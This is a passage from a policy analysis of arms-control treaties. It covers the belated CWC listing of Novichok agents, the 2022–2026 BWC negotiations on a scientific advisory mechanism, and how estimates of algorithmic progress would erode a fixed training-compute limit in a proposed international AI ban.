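Novichok agents were illegal as weapons even before they were listed. Article III of the CWC also requires parties to declare any chemical weapons they own, whether or not the Schedules list them, and in March 2018 the United Kingdom accused Russia of having failed for years to declare programmes dating from the 1970s. But because the agents were not on the Schedules, there was no routine oversight of anyone else who made them, including any laboratory that did so for research or to test protective equipment.

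The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains that from 7 June 2020 the usual Schedule 1 duties applied to the newly listed chemicals, and that states also had to notify the OPCW when they transferred any of them to another party. Before that date, a state could make or transfer most of the agents for a permitted purpose without telling anyone.

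The treaty had no express rules for declarations after a change to the lists, so the Secretariat had to adapt the ones it applied to new members and new facilities. A state already working with the agents had until 2 October 2020, 943 days after the Salisbury attack, to declare a facility for the first time. States also had to adjust their own laws. The Canada Treaty Series gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes came into force for Canada, eight months after the OPCW's date, without explaining the difference. Treaty drafters should write transitional rules in advance so that officials do not have to improvise them after the limit has changed.

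The delay also affected detection. In 2012 the SAB had warned that inspection teams could not analyse toxic chemicals outside the annex without sending samples to designated laboratories, which it called a weakness in detecting the return of chemical weapons. After the 2019 decisions, the OPCW began adding validated measurements of the newly listed agents to the reference database that its inspectors and laboratories use. This work might have started years earlier, but it would have needed samples or data that governments were keeping to themselves. Listing also left gaps. ChemistryViews, summarising a 2020 article by Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW laboratory, reported that the new entries were all agents developed decades ago and that information for analysing them and protecting people was still lacking.

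The delay also gave states time to avoid declaring facilities because, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, they would not have to declare under the new entries any facility they had dismantled before the amendment took effect. The 826 days between the Salisbury poisoning and entry into force were more than enough to demolish a site. In April 2018, a month after the British accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish its Shikhany site. It is unproven whether Russia used the delay to avoid declaring the site, and it said it was closing Shikhany because it had finished destroying its declared stockpile.

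An earlier listing would probably not have prevented the attack in Salisbury. A state prepared to kill a defector abroad was very unlikely to declare the poison, and the amount used fitted in a perfume bottle, far below what routine inspections of industry aim to catch. Listing the agents earlier would probably have brought smaller benefits, such as better reference data and protection. It would also have made it harder for any government to claim that an undeclared stock was innocent.

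### The Navalny agent

In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent. He survived this attack, which is separate from the epibatidine poisoning that European governments reported after his death. Germany, where he was treated, asked the OPCW for help. According to Kelle, the OPCW's summary of 6 October 2020 confirmed a Novichok-type nerve agent that was not on any Schedule. Its structure combined features of the second broad family and of the single compound that Russia had proposed.

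The new list had therefore left a gap between two of its entries, because one of them covered a single compound and none of its relatives. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned about this in April 2020. They recommended replacing the single compound with its whole family and adding another family from Mirzayanov's book that the Schedules still left out. Their description of the missing family fits what the OPCW reported about the Navalny agent. If the match is right, the agent's family had been in print for about twelve years when the attack took place, so the agent was not a new invention.

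The broad families did better than the narrow entry, but they could not cover a type of molecule that their drafters had left out. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long, and recommends that the parties reaffirm the general purpose criterion. He also points to a practical limit on broadening the families. A chemist can compare a molecule with a family description, but a customs officer usually cannot, and software that would do it for non-specialists still needs development and government acceptance.

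The general purpose criterion covered the agent used to poison Navalny, but this did not lead to an investigation in Russia. Russia first proposed an OPCW visit, but the visit never took place, even though the Director-General repeatedly said a team was ready. In October 2021 the United Kingdom and 44 other parties put formal questions to Russia, and its reply did not address them.

Adding the missing family would have meant starting the Article XV procedure again. Even if a government had proposed it on the day in April 2020 when Costanzi and Koblentz published their warning, the 90 days for objections and the standard 180 days before entry into force would have ended well after August.

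## How has the Biological Weapons Convention managed without a scientific review body?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has never had a scientific review body. Its parties have kept the ban current by wording it broadly and agreeing every few years that it covers whatever biologists have learned to do since. The BWC has no list of forbidden organisms and no inspectors, whereas the CWC relies on lists to decide what inspectors check, which is why Novichok agents could go unlisted for 23 years. In 2022 the BWC's parties decided to develop a scientific body as well, and four years later they were still negotiating over it.

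### A broad ban and a conference every five years

Under Article I, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Protecting people against disease counts as peaceful, so a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. The article also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The CWC has the same general purpose criterion but adds Schedules, which the BWC lacks. Because the criterion depends on purpose, the BWC already bans weapons made from viruses that do not yet exist.

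Article XII required the parties to meet in Geneva five years after the treaty came into force to review how it was working, taking new science and technology into account. The treaty requires only that one conference, but the parties have kept holding them roughly every five years. The ninth took place in 2022.

Governments try to end each conference with a declaration, adopted by consensus, on what the articles mean. In 1986 they agreed that Article I applies to all natural or artificially created agents and toxins. In 1996 they agreed that it covers genetic engineering and any applications of genome studies. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, so that year they also agreed that any use by a party would in effect violate it. Parliaments did not have to ratify these statements, and governments did not have to describe each organism precisely enough to put it on a list.

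This approach easily handles some new developments. In August 2026, the chair of the current talks pointed to recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses unknown in nature, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The BWC covers such viruses without amendment.

Mirror biology, the study of mirror images of the building blocks of all known life, is a harder case. Some fear that somebody could eventually build a whole organism from these mirror-image parts. Article I would cover a mirror-image bacterium made as a weapon, but it does not help governments judge how close anyone is to making one or which peaceful experiments deserve a closer look. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), listed a briefing on the subject for diplomats at the August session, and the briefing's organisers suggested that a future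 scientific mechanism could follow the field.

The declarations also require unanimity, and the Fifth Review Conference, which opened in 2001, ended without a declaration. The five years between conferences is a long time to leave a numerical limit unchanged. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a limit on training compute would in effect be 243 times looser by the next conference.

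Governments have tried to fill the years between review conferences with other meetings. The schedule for 2018 to 2020 included a two-day meeting each year on science and technology, open to every party and chaired by regional groups of states in turn (United Nations, 2019). These were meetings of governments, with no permanent membership of independent experts. The BWC's only permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit, had three posts from 2006 and gained a fourth for 2023 to 2027.

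Much of the scientific advice therefore reaches delegates informally. Before negotiations began one morning in August 2026, UNODA's programme included a 45-minute briefing for delegates on what the most advanced AI systems can do in biology. Three of the four listed speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which build such systems. Such a briefing can be honest and useful, but nobody then has to check the claims and write a finding that governments could cite.

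### Four years of talks

In the 1990s, governments negotiated a protocol of legally binding measures to strengthen the BWC. The talks collapsed in 2001, and nothing comparable replaced them for two decades. The Ninth Review Conference ended this deadlock on 16 December 2022 by creating a Working Group, open to all parties, to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. The United States welcomed the outcome but noted that the conference had not accepted all the US proposals, according to EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*.

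The BWC Working Group's mandate, reproduced in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers seven subjects, including verification and scientific developments. The conference separately decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to review science and advise the parties, which committed governments to work on a mechanism but not to establish one. The group, which decides by consensus, received 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, and the conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

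The group met on matters of substance twice in 2023 and again in August 2024. In December 2024 its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, proposed the science mechanism and a second mechanism for international cooperation, both with provisional mandates, according to Longterm Wiki. Delegates were still negotiating both the following August. Meyer issued a full draft report in October 2025, but the December session closed without adopting a report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025).

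Meyer then called an extra session for February 2026, barely two months later, to keep up momentum. CBW Events (2026) reported that a clear majority of delegates were frustrated at missing the 2025 target. The week came out of the time planned for August, so it added no negotiating time overall. In February, delegates had formally accepted about 70 per cent of the draft. By the end of the August session, they had accepted 93.5 per cent, either formally or in informal consultations.

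These percentages make the talks look closer to success than they may be. Acceptance is provisional, and if the whole report fails, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted. On the opening day in August, several delegations declined to confirm paragraphs that had already been settled informally. The text still to be agreed also contains the hardest questions.

The science mechanism also depends on a separate agreement about cooperation in peaceful biology. In August, delegates rearranged paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other, which Guthrie took as a sign of how closely governments connect them. The cooperation mechanism raises a decades-old dispute in which some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. This dispute over trade in laboratory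 equipment could therefore stop governments from appointing a panel of biologists.

Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. Russia does not publicly oppose scientific review. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a system under the BWC to assess progress in biology, along with a legally binding protocol on verification, according to Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*. The United States also held out on several points in August, including donations from outside the treaty's membership and references to gender and geography.

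### The mechanism in the draft

The October 2025 draft describes a mechanism with two standing bodies, and delegates changed some of it in 2026. Every party could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and prepare a broad review of the topics assigned to it. A smaller Reporting Committee would meet twice a year for three days and write findings and recommendations. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that in February 2026 delegates settled on "up to 25" members for the committee.

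For narrower questions, the parties could set up temporary working groups of up to 15 people, including outside experts. Under the October draft, the Reporting Committee would recommend a group and the chair of the mechanism would propose it to all parties. The group would start only if funding was available and no state objected within a set time, so a single government could block it. In February, delegates also agreed on 60 days' notice before a group first meets, though its members can shorten this if a question is urgent (CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)).

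As on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, the experts would serve as individuals, meet in closed sessions, record minority views and have no power to decide policy. Under the draft, the parties' compulsory dues would pay for all the regular meetings of both bodies and for the participation of the committee's members, whereas the OPCW's 1997 decision funded one meeting a year.

The BWC, however, has no Director-General, which makes appointments much harder. At the OPCW, the Director-General chooses the board from governments' nominees. Under the BWC draft, the Review Conference would appoint the Reporting Committee, and delegates asked in February what would happen if the conference could not agree. One suggestion was that the mechanism's chair compile a list in advance for the conference to adopt as a package. But the chair would then need to be in office before the conference that creates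 the mechanism had met. Guthrie thought there was a strong case for a special arrangement the first time.

The main argument about the mechanism on 18 August was over how often the experts should report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, Russia argued that Article XII assigns the review of science to the Review Conference, so annual reports should go to that conference. The United Kingdom replied that saving five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama said that governments would not wait five years to approve cooperation projects either.

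The next day, a small group led by Pakistan found a compromise. The Review Group would report to the parties every year, and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. Governments would get timely information, but it would reach them through the Review Group, where every government can have a nominee, so the committee's independent experts would not have the final say on what governments read. Iran had asked for this arrangement, in which the committee reports to the Review Group.

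### What was still in dispute in August 2026

In August, Meyer kept the role of consensus out of the open debate because delegations were so far apart on whether to write the words "by consensus" into several paragraphs. In February, some delegates had wanted to delete the words from the rule on choosing the mechanism's broad themes, because the Working Group would otherwise be telling the Review Conference how to run itself. Others had wanted to keep them.

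On 18 August the delegates accepted a paragraph under which the Review Conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism, leaving only the words "by consensus" open. If those words stay, one government could keep a theme off the agenda for five years or cause the mechanism to lapse. Supporters of the phrase can say that it changes little, because governments already take BWC decisions by consensus in practice. But writing it down would make it harder to create the mechanism now and to loosen the practice later.

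Meyer also set aside the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties, which in the October draft included assigning topics to the experts and managing the mechanism's budget. In August the United States, supported by France, Germany and South Korea, had proposed that the committee report to this meeting every year. Russia, Iran and Cuba resisted. Meyer suggested writing only "States Parties", so that the text would not name a meeting, but the United States preferred to keep the name. According to the United Nations transcript, on the last day Russia accepted a paragraph on filling vacancies in the committee but excluded the words that would have let the annual meeting fill them. The agreement on annual reports therefore left open which meeting, if any, could act on them between Review Conferences.

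Delegates also disagreed about how to select the experts. They settled several paragraphs on the committee's composition, but not those on geography and gender. Niger proposed that membership should reflect "equitable geographical representation", arguing that "due reflection" would commit governments only to trying. Many delegations supported this, and only the United States refused to join them. On the final day, Spain objected to a compromise that would have weakened the reference to gender balance. According to the United Nations transcript, Uganda's delegate said he would be shocked if experts discussed matters that affect his country, which has frequent disease outbreaks, without anyone from the region in the room.

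Delegates had nearly settled how to appoint the bureau, the chair and two vice-chairs who would run the mechanism. Under the October draft, the annual meeting or, in some years, the Review Conference would choose them. By August this had changed to the Review Group, which would choose them from its own members each year. On 18 August Russia withheld its agreement until other delegations confirmed a paragraph in a different annex. Two days later delegates had agreed on most of the bureau text, but two phrases, one of them about consensus, were still in brackets.

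Delegates argued longer over the experts' conflicts of interest. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, said that declaring them is routine in science. Russia called the paragraph unnecessary, because the government that nominates an expert guarantees that person's good faith. India suggested a voluntary declaration. Meyer asked whether the parties should blame the expert or the country if somebody lied, and nobody had a full answer. The United Kingdom offered the most practical remedy, a review of that person's membership by the chair of the relevant body. Russia's position is hard to reconcile with the rule that experts serve as individuals, because a government's guarantee gives the parties little information about a scientist's own shares or contracts.

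The Working Group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026 (UNODA (2026)). The annual meeting would follow from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. At the start of December, nobody knew whether the group would adopt a report. Even if it did, a conference of the parties would still have to approve the mechanism. Meyer told delegates in August that they might need to prepare parts of the report so that the 2027 conference could put them into effect at once, because measures that needed more preparation might have to wait until the next conference in 2032.

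Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic about an agreement, but warned that without one the whole process could implode and governments would not repeat the work. Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might serve better. He thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice. The protocol has no clause on international cooperation, so governments could discuss scientific advice there without balancing it against a cooperation mechanism.

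### Has the missing body done harm?

Guthrie points out that biological weapons did not become widespread over the past half-century, though many commentators had feared they would, and he gives the BWC a major part of the credit. He accepts that the treaty lacks an organisation and formal verification, which is why critics often call it weak. The BWC also has no list of agents to amend, so its parties never faced anything like the 600-day procedure that listed the Novichok agents.

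The one very large exception to this record is the Soviet Union, which joined the BWC at the start and then ran a huge secret weapons programme into the early 1990s. A science panel would probably not have exposed it, since such panels work from published research and whatever governments choose to share. Other states may have held back as much because germs are hard to control on a battlefield as because of any treaty. Both the Soviet breach and the otherwise good record are therefore weak evidence about whether the BWC needed a scientific body.

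The argument that the lack of a scientific body has harmed the convention is stronger when governments disagree about facts. Compliance with Article I depends on whether the types and quantities of agents a laboratory holds have a peaceful justification. This is partly a scientific question, and no standing body exists to answer it. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The parties held formal consultations in Geneva without reaching a common conclusion, and the UN Security Council later rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation. Russia's Sergei Lavrov was still questioning other countries' military biological work abroad in September 2026. An agreed technical standard for what protective research normally requires might have narrowed this dispute, although Russia could have rejected its application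 to the Ukrainian laboratories.

Allegations of use go to a separate mechanism under the UN Secretary-General, and governments now disagree about that too. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked for a review of the mechanism's rules, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026). The core procedures date from 1990. Some of the signatories may hope for weaker investigations, but procedures that old could well need revision. Without a standing scientific body, governments would first have to agree on who should advise the review.

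The range of questions is also growing. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, writes that biological threats now include AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel, and that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover all of them. Governments can agree in one sentence that Article I applies to all these threats, but they need more knowledge to decide which ones deserve money, inspectors or new laws. Those decisions will be much easier for wealthy states with their own experts than for the small delegations that struggled to follow the parallel meetings in August.

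Scientific advice can settle a dispute only if the experts can get evidence. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Doctors can often tell the two apart, because eating tainted meat typically causes disease in the gut and inhaling spores causes disease in the chest. A standing panel could have explained this to every government, but the KGB took the hospital records, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. The OPCW's board had the same problem getting evidence on the Novichok agents, and the draft BWC mechanism would give its experts no power to demand data from a state.

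## How fast does better software weaken a fixed limit on training compute?

The faster developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer operations, the more often the parties to an AI ban would have to revise a limit on training compute. Published estimates of this efficiency gain range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year.

If *g* is again the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, a fixed limit of *T* becomes *g*^*n* times looser over *n* years. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties have to lower the limit to *T* ÷ *g*^*n*. At *g* = 3, a limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP has to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two.

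The formula uses a single constant *g* for every developer and every size of training run. Real progress is less regular, which is one reason the estimates vary so much.

### How researchers estimate the rate

Most estimates of software progress come from data on existing models. For each model, a researcher needs a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of capability that works for both old and new models. The datasets are small because developers often keep training compute secret and new models soon reach nearly full marks on most tests.

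The best-known figure, about 3 a year, covers 2012 to 2023. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared how well 231 models predicted the next word in standard texts, mainly Wikipedia articles. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They then let each parameter and piece of data count for more over time, and estimated the rate of increase from the models' results. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes *g* about 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

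Developers adopted better methods and spent more compute in the same years, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. The formula also assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given date. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false, and that according to a critique by Parker Whitfill, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. But the study covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, so it leaves out later gains from post-training.

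In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and another team used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. To separate the effects of compute and software, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation share methods and data but differ in size, so the comparison shows how much capability extra compute adds. The team attributed the rest of the improvement among leading models to better software, with a central estimate of a factor of 6 a year.

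That estimate depends heavily on twelve Llama models, four in each generation. The first generation implies 5 a year and the second 4, but the third implies 20, and the team could not explain why. Their range across the three is 1 to 50. They also assumed software improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft agreement. His MIRI paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier one. The median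 fall was 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. Taking other research into account, his own guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Each line is fitted to only a few models, usually two to eight, according to the results tables in the full post on the forum LessWrong. At a score of 45, the slope implies a gain of about 30,000-fold a year. One reason is that xAI's Grok 3 reached this score with an enormous training run, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. Scher points out that nobody made tenfold algorithmic progress in that week. A commenter argued that Grok 3 and one large Llama model were driving the whole result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average gain fell to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the commenter withdrew the claim.

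Two other objections remain. Newer developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get part of their score from extra compute at inference, which the method doesn't count. Still, one of Scher's simpler checks is hard to dismiss. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed to reach a given score would fall about 40-fold a year.

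DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly four times the limit in Scher's draft treaty. Scher predicted that within a year some developer would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The commenter, who thought Scher's method overstated progress, guessed 3 × 10^23. On either guess, a developer could match a prohibited model a year later with one that needed only approval. The forecasts are hard to check because developers often do not publish the compute used to train their newest models.

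### Why the estimates disagree

The researchers are partly measuring different things. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability for about 3 per cent of the training compute. Scher counts such gains because latecomers do use existing models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate because their capability partly reflects the compute used to train the teacher.

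The right rate for an AI ban therefore depends on which models its drafters consider dangerous. If today's best models are already too dangerous to spread, the catch-up rate applies, because many developers could use those models' outputs to train equivalents with less compute. If the danger lies in models more capable than any that exist, developers have no stronger model to copy, and the slower rate at the frontier is a better guide. The MIRI draft aims to stop superintelligence and would let people keep using current models, so it depends mostly on the slower rate. But fast catch-up would still bring many more developers close to the frontier without breaking the limit.

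Estimates of software progress also depend on the level of performance researchers choose to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that an earlier estimate for image recognition could vary about tenfold between an easy level and a difficult one. Early models can reach an easy level by using more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little, while at a difficult level the methods seem to contribute almost everything.

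A newer paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), found both slow and fast rates of improvement in the same data. It studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared across the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5 a year measured between the midpoints of the two parts.

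The least compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell much faster. Among the major developers, it fell 50-fold in at most two and a quarter years, or nearly sixfold a year. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell about 8,000-fold, or more than fiftyfold a year. Even within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A treaty limit based on average progress would therefore be too loose for the most efficient developers, the ones it most needs to catch.

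Several other figures cluster around 3 or 4, but they are not independent measurements of the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: the 8-month halving time from Ho's 2024 work, a guess of about 4 a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 based on falling prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a closely related price estimate of 3.2 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This estimate measures how much software improvements have lowered the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, so it is only indirect evidence about training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 from research published in 2024, which matches the interval that Ho and colleagues found in data ending in 2023.

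Ho's best guess, in his review for Epoch AI, is that software progress is 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He fairly calls the evidence shoddy and says his number might change from day to day. There is decent evidence that recent progress has been faster than 3-fold a year, but the 60-fold figure comes from a weighted average that a few unusual models can shift.

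### The ban at 10^24 FLOP

The MIRI draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring above 10^22, which is 100 times lower. If the parties lowered the prohibition limit to hold capability constant, it would reach the monitoring limit after ln(100) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

| Yearly gain *g* | Upper limit needed after two years (FLOP) | Years until the upper limit reaches 10^22 | Years until one chip can do the work of 16 |
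|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

If the parties left both limits unchanged, then by the same dates a developer could train a prohibited kind of model without reporting it. The parties would have to lower the monitoring limit well before then to keep a margin between the runs inspectors watch and the runs the treaty forbids.

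Software also keeps improving while a proposal to cut the limit is pending. If training becomes 16 times more efficient each year and the proposal takes 600 days to enter into force, as the Novichok listing did, the upper limit should have fallen about 95-fold by then, nearly to the monitoring limit. Scher and colleagues expect some weakening even before the treaty begins, because methods will improve after the number is chosen.

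Clusters, the groups of chips that work together on a training run, raise a similar problem. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, describes a scheme in which AI chips in clusters above a certain size must move into monitored data centres, while smaller clusters stay where they are. Sixteen Nvidia H100-class chips fit in two servers. If each sustains 10^15 operations a second, together they reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years.

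Two years is a long time to keep an illegal run secret, and the developer's methods would be out of date by the end. But the time needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After two years of progress, those 16 chips could match the original two-year run in about 80 days at *g* = 3, 20 days at 6 and three days at 16. The last column of the table holds the running time at two years and reduces the number of chips instead. After one year of progress at *g* = 16, a single chip could do in two years what had needed all 16.

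This arithmetic probably overstates what very small clusters could do. Ho and colleagues warned that their work gives no compelling evidence that an extremely small model could be trained to match a much larger one, even with every modern improvement. A single chip also has limited memory, and Barnett suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to prevent dangerous training on them. He thinks limits on compute would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

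Small clusters could also work together. A hundred groups of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if the distance between them didn't slow them down, and developers are still improving distributed training. Barnett lists possible responses, including lowering the permitted cluster size and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, though he adds that a competent adversary might evade the providers.

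### Sudden jumps

Some of the largest gains came in single steps. The transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use, came out in 2017 and replaced older designs such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one piece at a time. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer needed 7.2 times less compute for the same performance, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and equated this to nearly two years of ordinary progress. To offset a saving of that size, the MIRI draft's upper limit would have to drop at once from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

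Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied the same change by experiment. They trained small LSTMs and transformers and found that the transformer's compute saving grew as compute increased. The saving was about 8-fold at an easy level of performance and 29-fold at a harder one, and they estimated that it was about 77-fold for the largest compute budgets of 2017. A 77-fold saving would bring the upper limit almost down to the monitoring limit in one step. Most of the other changes they tested each cut compute by less than half. The move to reasoning models may have been another large step, though much of that gain comes after pre-training.

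An automatic cut of the same size each year would therefore be too strict in quiet years and too loose after a breakthrough. A technical body might also fail to recognise the breakthrough in time. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method whose benefits grow with scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so its importance becomes clear only after somebody uses a lot of compute on it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, gives some evidence on how quickly outsiders could notice a change in the pace of AI progress. In simulations where the rate of improvement suddenly doubled, its method usually detected the change within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. On real data, it found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from April 2024. This was a change in overall capability, which more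 compute can also cause. The method also needs a steady supply of new leading models, which a ban would cut off.

### Would progress slow under the ban itself?

All these rates come from years of rapid growth in compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year for the largest models. If developers need large experiments to find better methods, a ban on large runs would also slow the software progress that weakens the limit. The parties could then revise the limit less often than the historical rates suggest.

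The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach and colleagues. The rate in Ho's 2024 paper implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly a decade, although nobody has directly observed a gain that large. Gundlach's team could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. They reached a total of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, only by extrapolating to the larger compute budgets of 2023. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data provided 88 per cent of this total, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both bring larger gains as compute increases, so much of the apparent progress may have come from using a few known methods on a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

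Because of the same result, *g* depends on which model researchers use as a baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers seems to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold, so the yearly gain against that baseline is zero. A treaty body that measured progress against an old baseline could keep cutting the limit even though developers had found nothing new.

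Other evidence suggests that compute matters most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attributed to compute 77 per cent of the score of the best early model in their data, and 88 per cent of the score of the best late one. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that worked well at small scale and then failed at large scale. Developers who couldn't do large training runs would have trouble telling those ideas from ones that work at large scale.

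One argument against the objection is that Gundlach's team ran experiments only up to about 10^18 FLOP, while the MIRI draft's monitoring limit is 10,000 times higher. The relationship they measured may not hold at that scale. They also did not run experiments on better data or post-training.

Data may be the larger omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that most of the gain came from better data. Their experiments were small, and they call it naive to conclude that data engineering produced most AI progress in those years. But if data matters this much, developers could keep collecting and filtering it under a ban on large runs. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks improved data is a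 better explanation than methods that depend on scale.

The ban would also leave room for fairly large experiments. Gundlach's team extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the level at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring. A developer with approval could train models with almost 80 times that much compute. The scale-dependent gains in the team's reconstruction would therefore remain available, and developers would miss only those that first appear above 10^24 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues found the largest efficiency gains in small models, which a ban would still permit. Some of those gains probably came from distilling larger models, but people could keep using existing large models.

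Existing models might also do some of the research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could produce rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, without a new large training run. Ho expects the need for training compute to limit this progress, but still sees about a 15 per cent chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI research is automated. Partly for this reason, the MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods, and *g* would then depend partly on how well the parties enforced that restriction.

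## What gains in capability does a limit on training compute leave uncounted?

A limit on training compute counts the operations that developers use to change a model's parameters. It doesn't count what people do to get more out of a finished model, such as letting it work for longer, running many copies or surrounding it with better software. Other gains come from training that the limit does count, but that yields far more capability per operation than the drafters expected. Drafters can reword the definition to include an activity it misses, but they have to lower the limit if the operations are already counted.

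### Two ways of counting

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the EU adds up the compute that goes into one model, including compute for fine-tuning and synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large pre-training run through its whole time in use, unless another company significantly modifies it. A developer therefore cannot restart the count by giving a later stage of training a new name.

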